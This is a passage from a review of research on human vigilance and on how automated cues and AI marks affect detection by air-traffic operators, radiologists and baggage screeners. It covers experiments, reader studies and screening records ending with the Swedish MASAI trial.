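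Detection could also fall without fatigue or boredom if people begin a watch expecting more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, they want more evidence before reporting one, much as people do when targets are rare in still images. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. People at first reported more signals than there were, then made fewer reports until the two numbers were closer. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people looked for an oversized disc in rows of six. Their criterion became stricter as the watch went on, especially when signals were rare, while d' did not change.

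Other studies have also found a fall in d'. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, put the average drop at 0.71 standard deviations. But people on watch raise so few false alarms that d' is hard to measure. Someone might detect 90% of signals early in a watch and 75% late in it, with no false alarms in either period. Researchers usually replace both zeros with the same small number, so d' appears to fall by 0.61. The person may only have become stricter about reporting signals, which would normally lower the false-alarm rate too, but here that rate was already zero.

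Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but some named animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Comparing responses to the targets and these lookalikes, the researchers found that the criterion became stricter over time but d' did not fall. Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to reject falling sensitivity in general, and they expect several causes to operate at once. One of these is not looking. Someone who daydreams for a minute makes neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d'.

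A cue could act on any of these causes. It could let a tired observer rest between signals, regain the attention of someone whose mind has wandered, or give the observer a good reason to expect a signal now.

### A spoken cue in simulated air-traffic control

Warm and colleagues review two experiments in which Hitchcock and colleagues tested cues. In the first, from 1999, people watched a simulated air-traffic display for planes on a collision course. Detection fell considerably over the session without cues, but stayed level when people received consistently reliable warnings that a signal was about to appear.

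The second experiment, from 2003, varied the reliability of the warnings. The display changed every two seconds for 40 minutes, and each arrangement of planes was visible for only 0.3 seconds. The planes were either almost black or a very pale grey that barely stood out from the background. In three groups, a recorded voice said "LOOK" to warn that a collision course would appear in one of the next five displays. These cues were 100%, 80% or 40% reliable, and the researchers told each group which to expect. A fourth group had no cues but heard the word "LOGGED" after each response, so that a voice alone could not explain any difference.

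All the groups performed similarly at first, but only the group with perfect cues kept this up to the end. Detection declined in the other groups, ending higher with the 80% cues than with the 40% cues, and lowest with none. The 80% cues therefore reduced the decrement. The 40% cues seem to have reduced it less, but Warm and colleagues give only the order of the groups, not a separate test of whether 40% cues were better than none.

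Hitchcock and colleagues argue that perfect cues let people save their energy, because they need to watch only after hearing a cue. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* describes a later version of the task in which 3.3% of displays, or about one a minute, showed a collision course. At that rate, someone with perfect cues would have to watch for ten seconds in each minute, or less than seven of the 40 minutes.

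Unreliable cues don't let people rest between cues if some signals come without warning. Warm and colleagues don't specify whether these cues missed signals, gave false warnings or both, but they say that people using them still had to attend continuously. If the cues announced only 80% of signals, someone who looked only after a cue could detect at most 80%.

The detection results fit the expectation account equally well. At one signal a minute, a perfect cue raises the chance of a signal in each of the next five displays from 3.3% to 20%. This increase is the same in the last ten minutes as in the first, so people have no reason to become stricter about reporting signals after a cue as the watch goes on.

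The researchers used ultrasound sensors in a headband to measure the speed of blood flow to each half of the brain, looking for evidence of exhaustion. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. In an earlier 30-minute watch by Mayleben and colleagues, blood flow slowed as detection fell. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing to detect, so watching the screen alone did not cause the slowdown.

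In the cueing experiment, when the planes were pale, blood flow on the right side of the brain ended the watch in the same order as detection, fastest with perfect cues and slowest with none. When the planes were dark, it slowed over the watch whatever the cues. Blood flow on the left side slowed with both kinds of plane, also regardless of the cues. Warm and colleagues argue that the right hemisphere controls vigilance and that cues affect blood flow there only when the task is demanding enough.

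This is limited support for resource theory. Slower blood flow could mean that people were running out of energy or that they were trying less hard. Warm and colleagues also describe a 12-minute watch for rapidly flashed letters in which detection declined while blood flow stayed the same. They suggest that blood flow may take longer to change, in which case it can't explain the early part of the decline.

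### Catching the automation's failures

In the air-traffic task, people still had to detect the signal after hearing a cue. In many cockpits and control rooms, automation detects and handles the signal, and the person's job is to notice when the automation fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this job, in which 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel levels while the automation monitored a set of gauges.

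*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, with 24 of these adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

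For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels. The groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but in every later block the constant-reliability group missed more of the faults that the automation had missed. After the fourth block, the varying-reliability group was catching over 80% of these faults. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off but left each person's other tasks unchanged. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

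People whose automation always caught 87.5% of faults did not differ reliably in detecting its failures from those whose automation always caught only 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore attribute the missed failures to the automation's constancy rather than to high reliability. They suggest that people form a fixed view of automation that always behaves the same way, even if it is mediocre, and then stop questioning it. However, the evidence that the level of reliability made no difference is weak. If the groups were equal in size, only about six people used automation at each constant level, and those at the higher level had only two failures to catch in each block.

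The instructions may also have made missed failures more common overall. The researchers told both groups to supervise the automation, but also to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the monitoring was automated. Since both groups were told the same thing, the instructions can't explain the difference between them.

A person can miss more of the automation's failures while the person and automation together catch just as many faults. Automation that alternates between the two levels catches about 72% of faults on average. If the person catches 80% of the rest, the pair catches about 94%. With automation that always catches 87.5%, the person would need to catch only about 55% of the rest to match that. In this experiment, the pair did better with varying reliability, especially after the automation stopped working. But Parasuraman and colleagues pooled the two constant levels for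 that comparison, so it doesn't show that a designer should make a good detector worse some of the time.

These results are consistent with the benefit of perfect cues in the air-traffic experiment, because the two studies scored people on different signals. The air-traffic experiment scored them on signals that the cues announced. In the flight simulation, the automation removed every fault it found, and the researchers scored people only on the faults it missed, which came with no cue and under a reassuring green light. The same detector could therefore help people catch the signals it announces and make them less likely to notice the ones it misses. A single detection rate for all signals would hide that drop in detection, just as an overall hit rate can hide a drop in detection of unmarked targets in an image.

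### Surveillance, drones and driving

Operators watching cameras or drone feeds have to search a complicated scene while waiting for something to happen. In one simulated drone mission, 16 military personnel searched for camouflaged targets, some of which were cued. The cues helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were right 75% of the time than when they were always right. This fits the idea that people who distrust an aid pay more attention to what it leaves unmarked.

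Training may affect who benefits. In the surveillance study *Hybrid Security Systems*, AI help made untrained people faster and increased their hits, but also their mistakes. Trained people also responded faster and missed fewer targets, without making more mistakes. The untrained group could simply have become more willing to respond, which would increase both hits and mistakes. These overall scores don't show whether the AI help slowed the decline in detection during a watch.

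Naval operators who search the ocean floor for threats work for long periods with software that highlights possible targets. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied both how well people do this task and how they judge their own performance. As the title indicates, fatigue affected the two differently. If that holds in real operations, supervisors can't assume that operators who feel confident are still detecting threats well.

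Drivers of partially automated cars do a job more like the one in the flight simulation, since they must watch the road for problems while the car does most of the driving. *Boring and Demanding* suggests that brief, occasional breaks to do a task unrelated to driving may reduce the decline in attention. This fits Mackworth's finding about the telephone call, but it may not apply to every watch. In a four-hour simulated drone mission, neither a secondary task nor a change in lighting clearly helped.

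### When a cue helps a watch

It is uncertain how accurate a cue must be within the range that matters most to designers. Hitchcock and colleagues' 2003 experiment shows that perfect cues can keep detection steady and that 80% accurate cues cannot, but it did not test anything in between. A cue that is right 95% or 99% of the time might remove nearly all of the decline, or its few errors might be enough to make people watch continuously again. The kind of error could also matter. A false warning interrupts a person's rest for a few seconds, but a person may miss a signal that the cue fails to announce.

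A cue also has to come early enough. In the same experiment, people had up to ten seconds' notice of a signal that lasted 0.3 seconds, but the researchers did not compare different amounts of notice. Warning people after the signal would have been useless unless they could replay the display, whereas late boxes worked well in Kunar's experiments because the mammogram was still there. The cue in the air-traffic experiments did not have to indicate a location, since everyone was watching a single small display. An operator with twenty camera feeds would need to know which one to look at, and the experiments did not test that.

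A cue can help more when signals are rare, but a good one is also harder to build. Baddeley and Colquhoun found the largest shift towards a stricter criterion when signals were rare, so an accurate cue could prevent a larger decline. But warnings, like marks on images, tend to be mostly false when signals are rare. A detector that gives one false warning every ten minutes would give 48 in an eight-hour shift with a single real signal. Hitchcock and colleagues did not vary how often signals occurred, so their results don't show whether people would keep responding to a cue that is mostly false.

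In the 2003 experiment, cues made little difference at the start of the session and more by the end, so the same cue might have had no visible benefit in a watch of only a few minutes. The experiment did not test cues beyond 40 minutes, but *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that air-traffic controllers regularly work shifts of more than six hours. In the four-hour drone mission, performance began to decline after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45. If other watches follow that pattern, the benefit of a perfect cue would stop growing after the first hour but would last for the rest of the shift.

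Depending on automation that misses signals is more dangerous when people have other duties. When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 study, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. When they also had to track a target and manage fuel, they missed many more failures if reliability was constant. Even the result for monitoring alone may not apply to a radar watch, because a faulty gauge stayed out of range for up to ten seconds. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's earlier conclusion that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay visible. Hitchcock and colleagues' participants saw very brief signals and had no other task, so the experiments do not show whether perfect cues would still prevent the decline if people had other work between signals.

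## Studies of radiologists and baggage screeners

Students and online volunteers may follow a mark because they know too little about the image to doubt it. To find out whether professionals do the same, researchers usually run a *reader study*, in which radiologists or baggage screeners judge a fixed set of images with and without the aid. The researchers already know the right answers, from biopsies and follow-up for medical images, and for bags because they put the weapons in themselves. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without an AI system.

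This design suits the study of unmarked targets because the same reader can look for the same cancer in both conditions. Researchers can also choose cases that the aid gets wrong, which would take years to collect in a clinic. If four women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist would see an unmarked cancer only once in 2,500 mammograms, on average.

But the selected cases also make the test unlike real screening. Half the women in Gommers and colleagues' study had cancer, and people who expect many targets search differently from people who expect almost none. In a test, a reader's mistake also harms no patient or passenger. Readers may also be new to the aid. Only one of the 22 British readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had used AI before, so they trained on 100 cases that showed the AI's decision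 beside the correct answer. When everyone reads the images first without the aid and then with it, the effects of practice or memory can be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

### Circles on chest X-rays

*Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) tested circles that the experimenters had placed themselves. Radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) with about two and a half years' experience of reading X-rays looked for faint simulated tumours, which were present in half of the images. Images without a tumour had circles in matching places, so a circle did not make a tumour more likely.

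In the first experiment, two short lines showed the residents where to look. The X-ray then appeared for a fifth of a second, and they judged whether there was a tumour at that place. Their AUC was 0.61 without a circle on the X-ray and 0.77 with one, although they knew the location either way. A later experiment suggests that the circle helped residents disregard the confusing anatomy around it. Blanking out three-quarters of the image around the location improved performance almost as much as a circle did, mainly by reducing false alarms, but it made no difference when a circle was already there.

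Circling a region also made residents disregard tumours outside it. In the last experiment, four residents judged two areas on each X-ray, one inside the circle and one just outside. The circle raised their detection of tumours inside it from 59% to 81%, but lowered their detection of those outside from 35% to 18%. False alarms outside stayed at about 15%, so the residents had not simply become stricter. AUC for the outside area fell from 0.62 to 0.56, though this drop could still be due to chance.

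Expectation cannot explain this drop, though it may explain the one in Moher and colleagues' letter searches. The residents knew that a tumour was equally likely in either area and that one area gave no information about the other, so the circle itself seems to have narrowed their attention. However, they had no time to move their eyes, whereas a radiologist at work can look again outside a circle.

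### Early mammography software

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the accuracy of real detection software. Seven radiologists read 120 cases without marks and with four versions of the software, which marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate version improved the radiologists' performance. Their performance fell as the software became less accurate, and they missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas.

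In Moher and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people with the less accurate aid found more of the unmarked targets. One difference is that the displays in this experiment never had more than one circle. A radiologist who sees two false marks on every image has to spend time dismissing them, even if distrust of the software is a reason to search elsewhere.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes one radiologist who ignored every marked region and reported only abnormalities elsewhere. This reader found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, compared with 76% of all abnormalities when there were no marks. More false marks led the reader to find fewer of the unmarked abnormalities. Ignoring the marks apparently did not remove their effect, but the unmarked abnormalities may have been harder than average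 to find, and one reader is too few to establish how common the problem is.

Two other studies support the idea that radiologists treat the absence of a mark as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 60 cases. Half were cancers, and the software had failed to mark an unusually large share of them correctly. Twenty readers who saw the software's output found fewer cancers than 19 others who read the same films without it, and the gap was widest for cancers without a correct mark. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill between the two groups. In the second study, Taplin used 341 mammograms from the late 1990s. According to Patient Care, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when the software had left it unmarked than when they worked without the software.

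In a 2012 study by Nishikawa and colleagues, radiologists acted on only about 30% of the marks that correctly pointed to a cancer. Most marks in routine screening are false, so dismissing them is a sensible habit, but it can cause radiologists to miss a cancer when the mark is right.

### Where radiologists look when AI marks the image

Newer systems make fewer mistakes. In Gommers and colleagues' study, the AI scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 without the AI to 0.97 with it. The radiologists found 87% of cancers with the AI and 82% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06), and they cleared about as many healthy women either way.

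In eye tracking, radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesions with the AI and 4.4 seconds without it. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with the AI and 11.1% without it. Both percentages are far below the earlier estimate of half a mammogram, probably because studies define coverage differently. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and let them move on, while high scores prompted a more careful look.

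An AUC for all cases together cannot show whether this narrower search made radiologists miss more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes, then without them at least two weeks later. When a box correctly enclosed a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered more of the lungs, so a correct box does not always make people stop searching early.

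The study's results for individual readers are more revealing. The boxes marked 96 of the 120 nodules and left 24 unmarked. The numbers below follow from Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| | Marked nodules found, no boxes | Marked nodules found, with boxes | Unmarked nodules found, no boxes | Unmarked nodules found, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 | 80 | 14 | 17 |
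| Radiologist 2 | 79 | 95 | 16 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 | 82 | 11 | 13 |

All three radiologists found more of the marked nodules with boxes. Radiologists 1 and 3 also found slightly more of the unmarked ones, but Radiologist 2 missed nearly all of them. Radiologist 2 was by far the fastest and agreed with the presence or absence of boxes on 95% of the X-rays. Yet with boxes, Radiologist 2 found 97 nodules in total, up from 95, and cleared 82% of the healthy X-rays, up from 63%. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the aid had helped Radiologist 2.

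*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent sign of harm. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with AI marks. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

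On this set of cases, the AI's output was no help in telling who had cancer. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers (65%) and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women (70%), so a negative result was no reason for reassurance. Readers who knew that such systems are usually accurate could hardly have guessed this. Including many cases that the AI got wrong makes its effect easier to measure, but also makes trusting it a worse policy in the test than in clinical practice.

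Some of the drop may instead have come from readers becoming less willing to call mammograms suspicious in general. With the AI, they also cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, up from 21%. If a stricter criterion explains that whole increase, an equal shift would have lowered detection of the cancers the AI missed to about 51%. This rough estimate, based on median scores, would account for more than half of the drop. The AI could have caused the shift, since each mark came with a score and a low score may have eased a reader's suspicions. Rereading could also have caused it, because everyone had first read the same images without the AI.

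### When the AI gives a wrong rating

A wrong rating of the whole image can lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer or recall a healthy woman, even though it does not misdirect the eyes as a wrong mark does. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The suggestions supposedly came from AI, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong.

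Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and 46% of those with a wrong one. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience reduced the influence of bad advice but did not remove it. The correct and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so these percentages do not measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. They also provide little evidence about whether experience helps someone find a target outside a box.

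Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray study, which found that boxes might make a wrong "normal" result from the AI less harmful, also tested whether it mattered if the AI's results were kept on file. Radiologists missed 33% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when they believed its result would stay in the patient's file, and about 27% when they believed it would be deleted. Radiologists may find it harder to contradict the AI when there is a permanent record, since a lawyer could later point to the disagreement. But the analysis included only four such cancers and five radiologists, so the difference is little more than one reading.

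### Baggage screeners and explosives detectors

Airport screeners examine colour X-rays of bags for guns, knives and bombs. At some airports, an automatic detector draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether to send the bag for a further search. Real bombs are so rare that airports add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and send staff through with test items. Even so, only 1% to 2% of images contain simulated explosives, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA.

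An aid may help little when a screener already recognises the target. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Half of each group could use an aid for finding guns and knives. Among students, d' was 1.49 with the aid and 1.15 without. Among screeners, it was 2.33 and 2.29, a difference that could easily be chance. The aid did make screeners more willing to report a weapon. Their reported average hit rate was about 84% with the aid and 76% without, and their false alarm rate was about 9% with it and 6% without, the same pattern as Aid A in the earlier table.

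Trained screeners also find bombs with wires and a detonator fairly easily, but a bare block of explosive can look like food or soap. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* and found that accurate detectors helped most with such difficult targets. One simulated detector caught 86% of explosives and gave false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, but screeners dismissed about half of its correct alarms for bare explosives, so they found fewer bare explosives than the detector did alone.

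The researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding alarms because so many are false. The dismissed explosives are better evidence for it than the agreement rates CASRA cites, although screeners may have examined some of the explosives closely and still not recognised them. Screeners agreed with 28% to 32% of alarms when 30% were correct, and with 48% when half were correct, but a screener who made no mistakes would have agreed with 30% and 50%. Checking the alarms also helped, because screeners cleared most of the false ones and sent few extra bags for a search.

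If 1% to 2% of images at a real checkpoint contain simulated explosives, only about 4% to 8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment. Screeners might then dismiss even more of the correct alarms.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), by the same team, examined bombs that the detector missed. In the study, 98 screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives hidden in laptops and other electrical devices. One group had no aid and saw the devices in separate trays. Two other groups had a detector that marked 75% of the bombs. One of these groups saw the devices in trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags.

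| | Devices in trays, with detector | Devices in bags, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs found | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Screeners with the detector found more bombs in trays than the unaided group, but their false alarms nearly doubled. Both aided groups found far fewer bombs than the 75% that the detector marked.

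Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the detector. The comparison with unaided screeners makes this less certain. Unaided screeners found fewer than the 54% of bombs found with the detector, so they missed more than 46%. The 60% miss rate for unmarked bombs in trays is not far above that, especially if those bombs were harder than average to find. There was no unaided group for bombs in bags. The detector did not impair the search for guns and knives, which it never marked. Screeners knew that it detected only explosives, so they could not take the absence of a frame as evidence that no other weapon was present.

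A frame in the wrong place can still interfere with that search, as Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They analysed data from 99 screeners in three groups. For every group, the detector marked 75% of the bombs and made 32 false marks. In one group, all the false marks were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third group had half of each. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups where false marks appeared on bags containing a weapon. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise.

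This result is hard to explain as a sensible response to the odds. In one group, every bag with a false mark, meaning a frame with no bomb in it, also contained a gun or knife. The screeners had 66 practice images with feedback, but nobody told them about this pattern. A screener who noticed it should have searched the rest of the bag more carefully and found more knives.

Distraction by the frame may not fully explain the harm either. False marks appeared on half of the knife images in that group but only a quarter in the mixed group. If the harm occurred only on images with a false mark, the mixed group should have lost about half as much, but it did at least as badly. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners found it harder to adapt to unpredictable errors. No group worked without the detector, so the experiment measures the effect of where the false marks fell, not the effect of having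 an aid.

Both teams recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm for a further search, so that screeners can't dismiss a true alarm. This is practical if the detector flags about 5% of bags but not if it flags 20%. Screeners would still have to look for weapons and bombs that the detector missed, and the rule does nothing to ensure that they do.

### Whether expertise protects searchers

The evidence does not support relying on expertise alone to keep highlighting from making people miss more unmarked targets. Taib and colleagues' experienced readers missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed, although a general change in how readily they reported cancer may account for part of the difference. The older mammography studies found similar effects, and trained screeners missed more knives when a frame appeared elsewhere in the bag.

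Other results are more encouraging. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, two of the three radiologists found at least as many unmarked nodules with boxes on screen as without them. The explosives detector did not impair screeners' search for guns and knives in electrical devices. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than the others did. The screeners' task was much easier, though, than searching for a cancer when a cancer detector has found nothing, because the missing frame was irrelevant to guns and knives.

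Experts do not necessarily defer less than novices. In Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment, screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and 96% of its "No target" messages, while students agreed with 58% and 88%. The "No target" messages were always correct, so the screeners may have agreed with them because of their own skill. The experiment did not test how they would respond if the aid missed a weapon.

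Signal detection theory suggests why skill might protect searchers from an aid's misses in some cases and not others. Suppose an aid has a d' of 2.0 and gives only a yes or no, half the images contain a target, and both kinds of error matter equally. An ideal searcher with a d' of 3.0 finds 93% of targets alone and should still find 83% of those the aid misses. An ideal searcher with a d' of 1.0 finds 69% alone and should find only 12% of those the aid misses, because their own weaker evidence rarely outweighs the aid's "no".

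A gun may be obvious to a trained screener, while a faint cancer leaves a radiologist with 20 years' experience almost as uncertain as a beginner. Training helps to the extent that it makes a particular target easier to recognise. Experts are most likely to miss targets that they still find hard to recognise and that the aid has not highlighted.

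## Results from deployed systems

Records from everyday hospital use are the best test of whether an aid helps in practice. They avoid the artificial conditions of a reader study, and they cover radiologists who have had months or years to form habits in using the marks.

Such records are much less useful for explaining the result. A cancer that everyone overlooks isn't recorded until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Doctors call a cancer that surfaces between two screening rounds an *interval cancer*, and the number of these is a programme's best estimate of how many cancers it missed, though not a very accurate one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer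 in only 37 of them (31%). The other 82 mammograms looked normal even in hindsight.

Clinics also can't tell whether a radiologist who reported a marked cancer would have found it without the mark. Airports, however, can see what their screeners miss, because they add weapon images to X-rays of real bags.

### The first mammography software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after promising tests on selected images. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for using the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

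Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined what happened as clinics adopted computer-aided detection software. They collected 429,345 mammograms taken from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics introduced the software during that time.

| The seven clinics | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
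| Hit rate, counting cancers diagnosed within a year | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Recalls and biopsies clearly rose with the software, but the rise in the hit rate could be due to chance, since only 156 of the mammograms read with it were from women with cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer it helped to find.

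These averages give a d' of 2.15 before the software and 2.13 with it, while the criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Aid A in the earlier table shows the same pattern. Fenton and colleagues concluded instead that the software made radiologists less accurate, because the AUC was 0.871 with it and 0.919 without. But that comparison includes the 36 clinics that never had the software. Their patients were older and their radiologists more experienced, and a statistical adjustment may not have removed the effects of all such differences.

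The extra recalls are harder to attribute to anything other than the software. The seven clinics started with a lower recall rate than the others, so some increase might have happened without it. But their rate rose well above the 11.2% at the clinics that never adopted the software.

In a later, larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 clinics, 25 of which had adopted the software. The odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman were 13% lower with the software. At a clinic with a false-alarm rate of 10% among healthy women, that would raise the rate to about 11.3%, a smaller increase than in the first study. The software had no reliable effect on the hit rate, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found with it were no smaller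 or less advanced than those found without it.

By the time Lehman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison, digital images had replaced film and the software had become routine. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. The hit rate was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and the recall rate was 8.7% with it and 9.1% without it. Neither difference was reliable. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience with it doesn't explain them.

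The 107 radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes didn't did worse with it, detecting 83.3% of cancers compared with 89.6% without it. A drop like that would occur if the software's marks made radiologists more likely to miss unmarked cancers, but the study's records don't show which cancers the software had marked. These radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. If cancer was as common there as in the whole study, those mammograms included about 230 cancers, and six percentage points of 230 is roughly 15 women. The radiologists may also have turned the software on for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

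Lehman and colleagues also estimated that, on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, a far worse ratio than in the earlier calculation of positive predictive value.

The software did seem to find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases per 1,000 with it and 0.9 without it. The programs were good at marking the calcium deposits that often accompany this condition. Some of these cases would become invasive cancer but others would never cause harm, so an increase in detection that comes mainly from this condition is of doubtful benefit.

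### One reader with software, or two readers without

A British trial from the same period had much more favourable results. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to different ways of reading their films. For 28 of every 30 women, the films were read both by two radiologists without software and by one radiologist with it.

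Together, the two procedures detected 227 cancers in the women who had both readings. Two readers found 199 of them, and one reader with software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and software, a small but reliable difference.

This doesn't contradict the American results, because the trial made a different comparison. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, and the registries compared that radiologist with and without software. ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* notes that at least 12 European countries had made double reading standard. For them the useful question was whether software could replace the second radiologist, who is expensive and hard to find. The trial therefore did not compare its aided reader with a single unaided reader, so it doesn't directly measure what the marks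 added.

Double reading raises cancer detection by 4% to 13%, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*. If so, one reader without software would have found roughly 176 to 191 of the 227 cancers, and the software added roughly 7 to 22. That would be a gain, whereas the Americans found none. One possible reason is that British radiologists recall far fewer women than American radiologists, who were already recalling about one in ten. Readers with a strict criterion for recall gain more from relaxing it, because the first few additional doubtful cases they recall are the most likely to be cancers.

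The hit rates of about 87% in the trial are also less informative than they seem, because they leave out cancers that both procedures missed. The American studies, by contrast, counted cancers that came to light within a year of the mammogram.

If the 199 cancers found by two readers and the 198 found by one reader with software together include 227 different cancers, both procedures found 170, two readers alone found 29, and the reader with software alone found 28. The two procedures therefore found almost the same number of cancers, but partly in different women. Some of that disagreement would appear between any two readings of the same films, since many misses are random.

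### The Swedish trial

Current software makes far fewer false marks than earlier software, and screening programmes use it for more than marking. The best evidence comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with an AI system or ordinary double reading.

In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to the copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, along with marks on suspicious places. They recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The caption to a published example, reprinted in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, describes radiologists reading the images first without the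 marks and then with them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The counts in the first two rows come from Healthcare in Europe and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
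|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

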